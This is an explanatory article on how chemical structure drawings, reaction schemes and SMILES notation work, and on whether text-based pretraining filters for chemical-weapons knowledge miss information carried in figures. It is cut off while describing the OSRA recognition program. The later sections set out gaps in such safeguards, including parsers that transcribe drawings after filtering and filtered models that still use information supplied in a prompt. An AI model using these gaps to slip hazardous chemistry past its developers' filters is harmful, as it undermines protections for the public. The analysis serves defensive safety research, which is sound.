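# Chemical structure drawings, reaction schemes and apparatus schematics as carriers of hazardous knowledge in AI training data

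## What chemical drawings record and how computers write molecules

A structure drawing is a two-dimensional picture of a molecule in which lines stand for bonds and corners or letters stand for atoms. Chemists use these drawings in journals, patents, textbooks and laboratory notebooks, often in place of a written name. A reaction scheme joins structure drawings with arrows to show which substances turn into which, and under what conditions. An apparatus schematic shows the equipment, with symbols for the pieces and lines for the connections. These figures have become relevant to AI safety because developers who want to keep knowledge of chemical weapons out of their models mostly filter text, while much chemistry is recorded in pictures.

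### Reading a structure drawing

Aspirin has the formula C9H8O4, which means nine carbon atoms, eight hydrogens and four oxygens. The usual drawing starts with a hexagon whose sides alternate between single and double lines. Two neighbouring corners carry side groups. A line runs from the first of these corners to a new corner, which has a double line to the letter O and a single line to the letters OH. Another line runs from the second to an O and on to another new corner, which has a double line to one more O and a single line with no letter at its end.

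The only letters in the drawing are four Os and one H. It has no letters for the nine carbons or the other seven hydrogens. NC State's textbook chapter *Drawing Chemical Structures* gives three rules for reading such drawings. A carbon atom sits wherever two lines meet and wherever a line ends. Hydrogens attached to carbon are not drawn, so the reader adds enough to give each carbon four bonds. Every other atom is shown by its letter.

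The carbon at the free end of a line has one visible bond, so it needs three hydrogens. Each of the four bare corners of the hexagon is a carbon with a single and a double bond, which count as three bonds, so each takes one hydrogen. The remaining four carbons already have four bonds each and take none. That gives seven hydrogens, and the H written in OH is the eighth.

The alternating lines in the hexagon are a convention. All six bonds in benzene, the plain six-carbon ring, are physically the same, and some chemists draw a circle inside the hexagon to show this. *Graphical representation standards for chemical structure diagrams* (Brecher, 2008), the recommended practice of the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC), allows both styles, so two pictures that look different can show the same molecule.

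Chemists also abbreviate common groups. "Ph" stands for phenyl, a benzene ring attached at one point, "Me" for a methyl group (CH3) and "Ac" for acetyl, the two-carbon piece on aspirin's ring oxygen. Aspirin's side groups can be written as OAc and CO2H. Some abbreviations are also the symbols of elements, such as Ac for actinium and Pr, which is both propyl and praseodymium. Brecher regards such labels as fairly safe in organic chemistry, where those metals rarely appear. Human readers infer the intended meaning without noticing, but software may not. "Ph" also looks much like Pb, the symbol for lead. *MolRecBench-Wild* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test built on 5,029 drawings from recent chemistry papers, shows a case in which the recognition program DECIMER read Ph as Pb.

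Plain lines can be just as easy to misread. Brecher points out that the same zigzag could be four tungsten atoms (WWWW), eight vanadium atoms (VVVVVVVV) or a chain of 17 carbons, and only context shows which is meant. In 2008 he advised treating computers as an "extremely specific" and "fairly stupid" audience.

Chemical drawings also use wedges to show how a molecule is arranged in three dimensions. A solid wedge is a bond that comes towards the viewer, and a hatched wedge is a bond that goes away. Aspirin needs neither, since the record at NCATS, a US government research centre, lists it as achiral, meaning that it is identical to its mirror image. Alanine, an amino acid found in food protein, needs them because its central carbon has four different neighbours, which can sit around it in two mirror-image arrangements, L-alanine and D-alanine. Both have the same atoms and bonds, so only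 the wedge distinguishes their drawings, and it can easily disappear in a blurred scan.

### The molecular graph and SMILES

A chemical drawing without its layout is a molecular graph, which consists of a list of atoms and a list of the bonds between them. Aspirin, leaving out the hydrogens, has 13 atoms and 13 bonds. *InChI, the IUPAC International Chemical Identifier* (Heller, McNaught and colleagues, 2015) describes such a graph as an undirected multigraph with coloured nodes. "Undirected" means that the bonds have no direction, and "multi" allows for double and triple bonds. The nodes are the atoms, and their colours are properties such as element and charge. The atoms' positions on the page matter only where they help to fix a three-dimensional arrangement.

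SMILES is a way of writing that graph as one line of text. David Weininger published its rules in 1988, and it remains the notation that most recognition programs produce. One SMILES string for aspirin is `CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O`. From left to right:

| Characters | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `C` | The carbon at the end of the acetyl group, with three unwritten hydrogens |
| `C` | The next carbon, joined to the first by a single bond, which needs no symbol |
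| `(` | Start of a branch from that second carbon |
| `=` | The next bond is double |
| `O` | The oxygen at the far end of the double bond |
| `)` | End of the branch; the next atom attaches to the second carbon again |
| `O` | The oxygen that links the acetyl group to the ring |
| `c` | The first ring carbon; lower case marks an aromatic atom, as in benzene |
| `1` | A loose end with the number 1, to be tied up later |
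| `cccc` | Four more ring carbons, each with one unwritten hydrogen |
| `c` | The sixth ring carbon |
| `1` | The matching number: this atom bonds to the other atom marked 1, and the hexagon closes |
| `C` | The carbon of the acid group, attached to the sixth ring carbon |
| `(=O)` | A branch with a double-bonded oxygen |
| `O` | The last oxygen; it has one bond and needs two, so it carries a hydrogen |

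To write a ring as a line of text, the writer cuts one of its bonds and labels both sides of the cut with the same digit. Wedges become a mark, `@` or `@@`, on the central atom. The strings for L-alanine, `N[C@@H](C)C(=O)O`, and D-alanine, `N[C@H](C)C(=O)O`, differ only in this mark. Seen from the nitrogen, the central carbon's other three neighbours run clockwise in the order written if the mark is `@@`, and anticlockwise if it is `@`.

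### One molecule, many strings

A SMILES string can start with any atom. The reference chapter *SMILES* lists `OCC`, `C(O)C`, `C-C-O` and `[CH3][CH2][OH]` as valid strings for ethanol, the alcohol in drinks. Aspirin has many more, and three databases write it in three different ways, which a character-by-character comparison would count as three substances. NCATS has `CC(=O)OC1=CC=CC=C1C(O)=O`. PubChemLite's *Aspirin* record has `CC(=O)OC1=CC=CC=C1C(=O)O`, with the last two pieces in another order, and the property database Chemeo uses the lower-case form from the table above.

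The remedy is a canonical form, one string that a fixed procedure picks out of all the valid ones. The procedure numbers the atoms by their place in the molecule, not by the order in which they were typed. In the version that Heller and colleagues describe, carbon comes before other elements, and atoms with fewer neighbours come before atoms with more. These rules are enough to number ethanol's end carbon 1, its middle carbon 2 and its oxygen 3, so all four ethanol strings come out as `CCO`. In larger molecules, some atoms tie. The program then compares the numbers of each atom's neighbours, renumbers, and repeats until the numbers stop changing. If atoms still tie, it tries the alternatives and keeps the result that sorts first.

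Heller and colleagues report that software makers each wrote their own procedure for producing canonical SMILES, and the procedures give different results. A canonical string from one program can therefore be compared only with others from the same program.

IUPAC and the US standards agency NIST began work on a common identifier, InChI, in 2000 to avoid this problem. InChI has one reference program, which builds the string in layers. Aspirin's string begins with `InChI=1S/C9H8O4`, a version label followed by the formula. The `/c` layer then lists the connections between numbered atoms, and the `/h` layer after it lists the hydrogens. Further layers record charge, three-dimensional arrangement and isotopes where needed.

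Search engines handle long strings full of punctuation badly, so there is also the InChIKey, which InChI Trust's *What is InChI?* describes as a condensed version with a fixed length of 27 characters. Aspirin's is `BSYNRYMUTXBXSQ-UHFFFAOYSA-N`, and all three databases agree on it despite their different SMILES. The software makes the key with a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that nobody can turn back into the text. The first block of 14 letters encodes which atoms the molecule has and how they connect. The second block mainly encodes their three-dimensional arrangement and isotopes. PubChem's *Acetylsalicylic acid, [carboxyl-14C]* (2011) record, for aspirin with one radioactive carbon atom, has the same first block as ordinary aspirin but a different second one.

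Two different molecules can share an InChIKey by accident. Heller and colleagues estimated a 1.3% chance of even one collision between first blocks in a database of a billion compounds, and by 2015 they knew of two reported InChIKey collisions. That risk is negligible for checking whether a program has read a drawing correctly.

### Drawings that stand for many molecules

A Markush structure is a single drawing that represents a set of related molecules. It has a fixed core and one or more variable positions, usually marked R1, R2 and so on, with a list of what each may be. It is named after Eugene Markush, the first inventor to get such a drawing into a US patent, and these drawings are still common in patents.

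A drawing can show aspirin's ring and its two oxygen-bearing side groups, with R1 on the ring oxygen standing for hydrogen or acetyl and R2 on the acid group standing for hydrogen or methyl. That one drawing covers 2 × 2 = 4 substances: salicylic acid, aspirin, methyl salicylate (oil of wintergreen) and methyl acetylsalicylate. Brecher's example has three options at one position and seven at another, which gives up to 21 molecules, or fewer if symmetry makes some of them identical. Patents often allow a whole class at a position, such as any aromatic ring up to a certain size, and then nobody can write out the full list.

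Markush structures are awkward for software in two ways. Ordinary SMILES describes one definite molecule, so a Markush structure needs an extended notation. Rajan, Brinkhaus and colleagues (2020) also note in *A review of optical chemical structure recognition tools* that the meaning of R1 usually appears in the text below the drawing, so software needs both the drawing and the text to interpret the structure.

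### Scoring an answer

Structure recognition is the conversion of a structure drawing into SMILES or a molecular graph. To measure how well a program does it, testers run it on drawings whose molecules they already know. The strictest common measure is exact match, the share of drawings for which the output denotes the same molecule as the reference answer:

$$\text{exact match} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[k(\text{output}_i) = k(\text{reference}_i)\right]$$

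Here N is the number of drawings, k is the canonical SMILES or the InChIKey, and the bracket counts 1 if the two agree and 0 if they do not. Suppose a program reads four drawings of aspirin, and the reference answer is `CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O`:

| Output | Substance | Score |
|---|---|---|
| `CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O` | Aspirin | 1 |
| `OC(=O)c1ccccc1OC(C)=O` | Aspirin, written from the other end | 1 |
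| `CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)OC` | Methyl acetylsalicylate | 0 |
| `O=C(O)c1ccccc1O` | Salicylic acid | 0 |

Exact match is 2/4, or 50%. A naive comparison of the characters would have given 25%.

How strict the test is depends on what the testers compare. Yang and colleagues scored some programs bond by bond on the molecular graph as drawn. They marked down Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for labelling the bonds of a benzene ring as aromatic, which is chemically correct, because the drawing showed alternating single and double bonds. A comparison of canonical SMILES would have treated the two forms as the same. When Yang and colleagues scored by SMILES, however, they had to simplify some unusual bonds that standard SMILES cannot express, so an output could pass without capturing everything in the drawing.

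Exact match gives no credit for a near miss. Tanimoto similarity does. A program first reduces each molecule to a fingerprint, a set of small structural features that are present in it, and then divides the number of shared features by the number that occur in either molecule:

$$T(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{c}{a+b-c}$$

where a and b are the feature counts of the two molecules and c is the number they share. Real fingerprints often have a thousand or more possible features. A toy one with eight is enough to compare aspirin with the third output in the table. Both have a benzene ring, a methyl group, a carbon–oxygen double bond, an ester group, a ring–oxygen bond and a ring–carbon bond. Only aspirin has an O–H group, and only the other molecule has an oxygen–methyl bond. So a = 7, b = 7 and c = 6, and T = 6/(7 + 7 − 6) = 0.75.

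An answer that scores 0.75 describes most of the drawing correctly but identifies the wrong substance. The extra `C` at the end of the string replaces the acid's hydrogen with a methyl group, so the substance is no longer a carboxylic acid. PubChemLite's *Methyl acetylsalicylate* record gives it the InChIKey `ONWPLBKWMAUFGZ-UHFFFAOYSA-N`, whose first block looks nothing like aspirin's. Smaller errors can matter more. `CCO` is ethanol, a liquid at room temperature, while `COC`, with the same atoms in another order, is dimethyl ether, a gas. L-alanine and D-alanine have a Tanimoto similarity of 1 if the fingerprint ignores three-dimensional arrangement, although the body handles them differently. Tanimoto similarity is useful for distinguishing a program that nearly works from one that guesses, but exact match is the better guide to whether anyone could rely on the output.

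### What schemes and schematics add

A structure drawing identifies a substance, and a reaction scheme shows how one substance becomes another. Starting materials appear to the left of an arrow and products to the right, with the other ingredients, the temperature, the time and often the yield above or below it. SMILES can record which substances react and what they form. Daylight's *SSMILES Tutorial* writes the reaction of acetic acid with ethanol, which gives ethyl acetate (a solvent in nail polish remover) and water, as `CC(=O)O.CCO>>CC(=O)OCC.O`. Full stops separate the substances and `>>` is the arrow. This string does not record the temperature or the time. In a figure with several arrows, the reader must also follow the order of the steps across the page.

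An apparatus schematic records how equipment is arranged and need not show any molecules. In a school laboratory, a condenser standing upright on a flask returns the vapour to the flask as liquid, so a mixture can keep boiling without any being lost. Nearly the same parts distil the mixture if the condenser slopes down towards a second flask, where the liquid collects.

### Why developers care about figures

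Pretraining data is the huge collection of documents from which a language model first learns, by repeatedly predicting what comes next in them. Developers gather it from web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code, and the model learns much of what these contain. Some of that knowledge could help a person make a chemical weapon. Developers can later train the model to refuse requests for it, but users sometimes get round refusals, and anyone with a copy of an open model can train the refusals away. Removing hazardous documents before training leaves the model with less dangerous knowledge to reveal. The usual tool is a text filter, which uses a keyword list or classifier to select documents based on their text. Weapons chemistry overlaps with medicine, farming and industry, so a crude filter also removes useful science.

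A figure can carry hazardous knowledge past this step if the information appears in the drawing but not in the document's text. This matters only if a model trains on images or software first converts the drawing into notation. On its own, a structure drawing of a well-known substance adds little to what chemical databases already contain, but a reaction scheme or apparatus schematic can show part of a procedure, which is harder to find elsewhere.

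## What a text filter sees when a document contains a drawing

A text filter works on the text that a document parser produces from a PDF. How the parser handles a figure therefore determines how much information about the figure reaches the filter.

An invented paper on the breakdown of aspirin serves as an example. Aspirin left in damp air smells of vinegar because it slowly reacts with water and splits into salicylic acid and acetic acid, the acid in vinegar. The chemists draw this change as a reaction scheme, in which they label aspirin 1, salicylic acid 2 and acetic acid 3. After that they use the numbers, as chemists often do to avoid repeating long names. One sentence in the results reads "After six weeks in the humid cabinet, samples of 1 also contained 2 and 3." The caption is "Scheme 1. Breakdown of 1 in moist air."

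### Four fates of a figure

The parser can drop the scheme, keep it as an image, describe it in words or transcribe it into SMILES. The parsed text then has one of these in the scheme's place:

| What the parser does | What the filter receives |
|---|---|
| Drops the scheme | `Scheme 1. Breakdown of 1 in moist air.` |
| Keeps it as an image | The same caption and a file name, such as `scheme1.png` |
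| Describes it | The caption and `A ring with two side groups reacts with water to give two products.` |
| Transcribes it | The caption and `CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O.O>>O=C(O)c1ccccc1O.CC(=O)O` |

The word "aspirin" appears in none of them.

If the parser drops the figure and the model trains only on text, the model learns nothing from the drawing, so the filter doesn't need to detect it. Reflection, the company behind an open model called Beam, replaces pictures in programming notebooks with short text placeholders, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It converts PDFs to Markdown, a plain-text format with simple marks for headings and tables, using optical character recognition (OCR), which turns pictures of text into characters. Reflection names equations, tables, code, lists and footnotes as examples of what the conversion preserves, but gives no rule for figures. To exclude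 material of little training value, it also removes documents with too few characters per page. This removes "image-heavy and otherwise sparse documents", presumably including files that consist almost entirely of drawings.

*PERELMAN* (2025), a system for analysing scientific literature, uses a parser called Docling to convert each paper to Markdown. Docling saves the figures as images in a separate folder, with any captions it finds, and the Markdown contains only references to the image files. For a text-only model this amounts to dropping the figures, but a multimodal model can train on the images, so a text filter is not enough.

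Developers of multimodal models filter images, but often for things other than hazardous chemistry. *MindVL* (2025), which describes a model trained on 447 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), lists scores for pornography and violence, watermarks, visual appeal and the match between image and caption. *Xuanwu* (2026) describes a safety model that removes sexual images and other content that breaks the rules. Judging from what these filters measure, they would hardly separate a drawing of a painkiller's structure from a drawing of a poison's, since both are black lines on a white background. This inference would be easy to test.

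A description gives the filter ordinary prose, which text filters handle best, but how much that helps depends on how specific the description is. "A ring with two side groups" fits thousands of substances, while "aspirin breaking down in water" would match a keyword list. MindVL describes using a model to write new captions for images whose original text fits them badly, so a drawing can gain a description even if the document parser never wrote one.

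Transcription puts the most information into the text. The SMILES line in the table identifies all four substances exactly, including the water, and a text-only model can learn from it. The filter receives the same line if it runs after transcription. If a developer filters first, the line enters the training data unchecked.

### Parsers that turn drawings into SMILES

DeepSeek-OCR, which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released in October 2025, can transcribe chemical structures as part of ordinary document parsing. To teach it chemistry, Wei, Sun and Li (2025), in *DeepSeek-OCR*, used the software library RDKit to render SMILES strings from the PubChem database as drawings, producing five million pairs of drawing and notation. They also rendered ten million charts and a million geometry diagrams, and collected 30 million PDF pages for ordinary text.

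The model first produces the text of the page, with or without the layout. A feature called deep parsing can then run the model again on the images inside the document. The prompt is the same for every type of image, but the model returns a table for a chart, a caption for a photograph and SMILES for a structure drawing.

Wei and colleagues report that the model can process more than 200,000 pages a day on a single A100 GPU, a data-centre chip from 2020, and 33 million pages a day on 160 of them. One chip would take about five days to process a million-page archive. Wei and colleagues explicitly present the model as a way to produce training data for language models. They do not say whether the page rate includes the extra passes for deep parsing, and they give no accuracy figure for chemical structures. All five million chemical training examples are synthetic drawings, so the model's performance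 on old scans is an open question.

Whether a drawing reaches such a model can depend on the publisher's file format. *LitMOF* (2025), a project to correct and extend a database of metal-organic frameworks (porous crystals made of metals and carbon-based linkers), uses DeepSeek-OCR to extract text from PDFs. Papers from Elsevier and the American Chemical Society come as XML, and those from the Royal Society of Chemistry come as HTML. A conventional parser turns these into plain text, so their drawings never reach the OCR model.

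A newer parser, Infinity-Parser2, can also output SMILES. INF Team's *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) says that labelled drawings from real documents are scarce, so the team generated 5.9 million synthetic ones, using four rendering programs to vary the style. It included 315,000 of them in a final training set of about five million samples. Reading a structure drawing and parsing a whole page are separate tasks, and the user chooses between them in the instruction. To create training labels for the whole-page task, the team split real pages into text, mathematical formulas and tables and sent each to a specialised model. The report names no such model for structure drawings. A developer who only asks for a page as Markdown may therefore still lose the chemical information in its drawings.

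The same report describes a common alternative design, used by the parsers MinerU2.5 and PaddleOCR-VL. One program divides the page into regions and classifies them, and other programs then read each type of region. The later programs can rarely correct a misclassification, so a structure drawing classified as a decorative picture would probably never reach a program that can read it.

Projects that need the chemistry tend to add a dedicated step to extract it. *ElectroChemLLM* (2026) covers 15,000 papers on battery electrolytes and carbon dioxide conversion. Its developers found no ready-made parser that recovered every type of content well enough, so they send each type to its own tool and merge the results. *MolParser-Mobile* (2026) presents a specialist recogniser for mining the chemical literature at scale. Its training data included 10.3 million drawings from real documents.

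Transcribing the drawings in a whole training corpus is therefore feasible, but someone has to decide to do it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes Reflection's PDF pipeline at length and does not mention transcribing drawings.

### A keyword list and a classifier

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, give a detailed public account of a hazard filter. They wanted to know whether removing dangerous subjects from the training data would make open models harder to misuse. Their target was biology, and they measured it with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for knowledge useful to a bioweapons programme without being dangerous themselves. The filter works as follows:

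1. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, goes through 24,453 documents on dual-use biology and extracts key terms. These form the keyword list.
2. A program searches every document in the training data for the terms. If it finds fewer than two, the document stays and nothing else checks it.
3. If it finds two or more, the document goes to a classifier. This is a small language model, ModernBERT-Large, with extra training on 198,184 labelled documents. It estimates the probability that the document is unsafe, and documents above a set threshold leave the training data.

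In the main pretraining data, 91.58% of documents passed the keyword search and never reached the classifier. The keyword search ran first because it takes very little computation. The classifier accounted for an estimated 0.83% of the computation used in training, and running it on every document would have taken far more.

A similar filter for painkillers would catch the invented aspirin paper if "aspirin" and "salicylic acid" appeared anywhere in the text. If the paper used only drawings and numbers instead of those names, it would pass with the other 92%.

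O'Brien and colleagues relied on keywords even more than this design suggests when they filtered the data for their models. For the main pretraining phase of 500 billion tokens, they removed every document with two or more listed terms, 8.42% of the total, and did not use the classifier to spare any of them. They used the classifier in only one version of the filter, and only for a final phase of 50 billion tokens of selected data. In that phase it cleared nearly half of the flagged documents, which cut the share removed from 9.36% to 4.96%.

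The filtered models, which had 6.9 billion parameters, scored at about chance on biology questions in a format that prevented them from comparing the answer options. They showed no apparent loss of general ability. They also withstood 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of material that had been removed, over ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards could withstand. Because the models were text-only, the experiment could not show what figures would have added. O'Brien and colleagues suggest studying multimodal models in future work.

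### Anthropic's comparison of classifiers

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic set out to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. They compared six ways of classifying documents.

The filter that needed the least compute scored each document by how densely it contained names from a list of those that call for caution. fastText, which learns from words and pairs of words, needed slightly more. Another method used a small language model with extra training on labelled examples, and another gave the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet written rules in its prompt. The last compared how well two language models predicted a document, one of them specialised in harmful material. If the specialised model did much better, the document was probably harmful.

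Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents for testing the classifiers, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered ordinary chemistry and biology questions to produce harmless texts, and a version of the model without the usual refusals answered weapons-related questions to produce harmful ones. On this test set, the larger model with written rules had an F1 score of 0.96 and the small trained model had 0.94. F1 combines the share of flagged documents that are harmful with the share of harmful documents that are flagged, and a perfect score is 1. The researchers used the small model because the larger one would have cost too much to run on a whole corpus.

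They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, with the same number of examples. On multiple-choice questions about weapons-related subjects, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction, which makes sense only in relation to guessing. The questions have four options, so a model that knows nothing scores 25%. The share of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing that the filtered model kept is

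$$\frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 0.67$$

and the lost share is therefore about 33%. In plain accuracy, the drop is 2.9 percentage points.

That estimate is fairly rough. Each accuracy has a margin of ±0.4 points, so the reduction could be anywhere from 25% to 41% if the two are off in opposite directions. The unfiltered model also had little hazardous knowledge to begin with, so the experiment is better evidence that filtering works at all than of how much it would remove from a stronger model. At the chosen threshold, scores did not drop significantly on any of the harmless tests, which included ordinary chemistry and biology.

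All six methods classify text. Neither Chen and colleagues nor O'Brien and colleagues report a test on images.

### Newer filters and developers' own practice

Work from 2026 has refined these methods, but it too deals with text or sequences of letters. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) judge individual tokens instead of whole documents. They removed medical knowledge as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text no better than a model trained on unfiltered data with about 7,000 times less computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the factor was about 30.

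Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also used medicine. They started from a filtered corpus and, at intervals during training, adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting medical text. In a billion-parameter model, undoing this took more than 20 times as much medical text as undoing filtering alone. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) instead leaves hazardous sentences in the training data and puts a special marker in front of them.

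The clearest examples of filtering something other than prose come from biology. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tests filtering on models that learn from protein sequences, which are strings of letters that stand for amino acids. It also gives two examples of existing practice: the training data for Evo 2, a model of genomes, leaves out viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells, and the data for the protein model ESM3-open leaves out many viral proteins. These exclusions depend on what a sequence is, not on whether nearby text mentions a virus. A filter for structure drawings could work the same way, but it would first have to identify the molecule in the drawing.

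It is hard to find out what AI companies do with their training data. Rathi and Radford write that most frontier labs use basic data filtering as part of their safety work, citing documents from OpenAI and Google among others. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues examined several such statements from developers and found that none gave precise details of what had been filtered, how, how much, or how well it had worked. Without those details, an outsider cannot tell whether a filter ever receives the content of a figure.

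The *Beam Model Technical Report* is more open than most about data, and it describes safety filtering limited to sexual content and personal information. Reflection writes that its future filtering will include "tailored proactive detection for individual harms", which suggests that Beam's training data did not go through a dedicated filter for weapons chemistry.

Reflection also reports that a standard set of rules for cleaning web text would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in the science, mathematics and code datasets it curated from the web. It used separate rules for each subject instead. That is sensible for a company that wants a model to be good at science, but it leaves more specialist material in the data, so a hazard filter has more to catch.

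### Why drawings are difficult for these filters

If the parser has dropped a drawing or kept it as an image, phrases such as "compound 3" and "Scheme 1" may be all that remains of it in the text. These phrases are useless in a keyword list because they occur in papers on every kind of chemistry. If the parser has transcribed the drawing, the text contains notation, which a list of words will not match. Developers could add SMILES strings to the list, but the matches would be reliable only if the same program had first put all the strings into canonical form.

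It is less clear how a classifier would handle a page of bare SMILES, and neither study measured this. A classifier learns from examples, and the examples in both studies were mostly or entirely prose. O'Brien and colleagues used biology documents and general text, and Chen and colleagues tested theirs on written answers to questions. This suggests that such a classifier may have no useful way to score the page. It might still recognise aspirin's string, because many web pages print it next to the name, but an obscure compound's string would be harder to recognise.

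One result from Chen and colleagues makes the worry more plausible. They used the larger model with written rules as a second check on the small model's decisions. Although the larger model had scored best on the generated test documents, a model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They tentatively attribute this to differences between real pretraining documents and the generated ones. Bare notation differs from those test documents much more than ordinary web text does, so a classifier's good score on prose is weak evidence of how it would handle notation.

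Filters can also remove harmless text. The pipeline in *Xuanwu* removes text that a simple language model predicts very poorly, because such text is often garbled. A long list of SMILES strings might also be predicted poorly, and the filter would then remove aspirin along with dangerous compounds. This would lower the risk, but the model would also lose a good deal of ordinary chemistry.

*Mark, Don't Erase* argues that keyword rules cannot separate hazardous from harmless knowledge in dual-use fields, because the two share vocabulary and concepts. In prose, a classifier can partly overcome this by using the context in which the words appear. A drawing and a caption full of numbers provide very little of that context.

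### When the rest of the document names the subject

These gaps matter only if the rest of the document is equally uninformative, which is rare in research papers. The aspirin paper would almost certainly have "aspirin" in its title. The word would appear again in the abstract and reference list, and "salicylic acid" would probably appear somewhere too. A filter that works on whole documents needs only a few such words to remove the paper, including the scheme, even if it can't interpret the drawing.

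The filter in *Deep Ignorance* flags any document that contains at least two listed terms, and O'Brien and colleagues deliberately chose to remove too much rather than too little. For complete papers on a well-known hazardous subject, a broad keyword list like this one is probably a decent substitute for a filter that looks at the figures. A developer could check this by counting how many of the drawings of concern in a sample of papers are in documents that the text filter already removes.

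The argument depends on the drawing and the text staying together. Many image datasets include only a line or two of text with each picture and omit the original paper's title and abstract. Authors also often publish supplementary files separately from the main article.

Newer filters may also weaken the argument. Rathi and Radford's method removes only the unwanted tokens and keeps the rest of the document. It preserves useful science better, and their results in text are stronger. In a multimodal corpus, however, the filter could delete the sentences that explain a scheme and leave the scheme itself, unless the developer adds a rule for figures. *Mark, Don't Erase* marks sentences in place, which raises the same problem because a marker in front of a sentence does not change the drawing next to it.

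A drawing that has lost its text is also less informative to a model. A reaction scheme with unexplained numbers may not show why anyone would run the reaction or how well it works. A single structure drawing loses less, because it identifies the molecule without the text.

### How much chemistry appears only in drawings

How serious the gap is depends on how much information documents give only in drawings and not in their text. *Document Parsing Unveiled* (2024), a survey of parsing methods, calls structure drawings the "primary medium" for showing molecular structure in scientific papers and patents. This judgement of their importance doesn't measure how often the text repeats the same information.

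The training data of *MolParser-Mobile* contains 10.3 million real drawings, so the total volume is large. This count doesn't show what share of the molecules appear only as drawings, because many of them may also be named in the text of the same document.

To measure the share, software would convert every drawing, chemical name and SMILES string in a document to an InChIKey, then count the keys that come only from drawings. Suppose the text of the aspirin paper mentions aspirin and acetic acid by name but refers to salicylic acid only as 2. One of the scheme's three labelled substances then appears only in the drawing, so the share is one third.

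Recognition errors would inflate the share of molecules that appear only in drawings. If the software misreads a drawing of aspirin, the wrong key matches nothing in the text, and aspirin counts as drawing-only even if the text names it. The share would fall if the count included supplementary files, where chemists often give the full names of the compounds they made.

Even an accurate count of molecules would leave out part of what a reaction scheme records. The text may name salicylic acid and aspirin without saying that one turns into the other, in which case only the arrow in the drawing shows the conversion.

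### Filtered models can still use what is in the prompt

Filtering affects what a model learns in training but does not stop it from using information that someone supplies later. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from biology paper abstracts. The questions were meant to be hard for non-experts but trivial for anyone who had the abstract. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models did well, much like the unfiltered one.

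A second safeguard, circuit breaking, is extra training that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material while leaving other material alone. Models with this training resisted answering even when the abstract was in the prompt. But no combination of safeguards held up when the researchers first trained the model further on the removed subject and then supplied the abstract.

Structure recognition can happen after training. If a program converts a drawing to SMILES and puts the string in a prompt, a filter on the training data does not affect that step. O'Brien and colleagues note that a model with a search tool may add little in such cases, since people could use the search tool themselves. This argument is weaker for drawings, because a person who finds a reaction scheme may not be able to read it.

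How much a filtered model could do with the notation is a separate question. In the test, the model only had to find answers stated in plain-English abstracts. A line of SMILES contains no such answer, so the model would have to apply general chemistry to get anything useful from it, and a well-targeted filter leaves much of that chemistry in place.

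## How rule-based software such as OSRA reads a structure drawing

Structure recognition is much older than language models. Researchers published the first work on it in 1990, when databases could search the words of an article but not its drawings. Chemical drawing programs store a molecule's atoms and bonds, so a chemist can export a drawing as SMILES. Saving the drawing as an ordinary image discards that information, and older papers exist only as scans of printed pages.

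The first complete system, Kekulé, appeared in 1992, and IBM's OROCS and a program called CLiDE followed a year later. Kekulé and OROCS relied partly on their users. According to Rajan and colleagues, Kekulé prompted its user to type in any label it could not read, and both programs let the user correct the finished molecule.

Most of these early programs were closed and commercial. Igor Filippov began OSRA (Optical Structure Recognition Application) in 2007 and published it with Marc Nicklaus in 2009. According to *Open Data, Open Source and Open Standards in chemistry* (2011), the aim was to make the first free, open-source tool of this kind, using existing open-source parts wherever possible. SureChEMBL, a database of chemistry in patents, keeps a copy of the code.

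### Aspirin, step by step

Suppose a scanned page contains the usual drawing of aspirin. OSRA first converts the page to shades of grey and then to pure black and white. The standard grey formula is a weighted average of red, green and blue, which turns pure yellow into 227 on a scale where 255 is white. Many drawings show sulphur in yellow, and those letters would vanish. OSRA uses the lowest of the three colour values instead:

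$$\text{grey} = \min(R, G, B)$$

Yellow has no blue, so it becomes 0, which is black. Aspirin's oxygens, which databases often colour red, also become black. But a bright yellow background turns black too, and the lines disappear into it.

The program then looks for rectangles that could contain a structure. In the 2009 version, at most 20% of the pixels in a rectangle may be black, and neither side may be more than five times as long as the other. At higher resolutions, both sides must also be longer than 50 pixels. If the rectangle is full of specks, OSRA smooths it.

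Next, OSRA thins every line to a width of one pixel and passes the result to Potrace, a general-purpose library that turns a grid of pixels into smooth curves. OSRA treats a sharp corner in a curve as a possible atom if the line deviates from its course by at least two pixels. Filippov and Nicklaus preferred this test to measuring the angle, which is unreliable when a line is only a few pixels long.

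A drawing of aspirin has 18 lines because five of its 13 bonds are double, and each double bond takes two lines. OSRA finds the double bonds by pairing parallel lines of about the usual bond length. It sets the usual length at the 75th percentile of all the bonds it has measured, so that a few stray fragments do not distort the figure. The 13 bonds have 26 ends, which the program has to merge into 13 atoms. For example, three bond ends become one carbon at the ring corner that holds the acid group.

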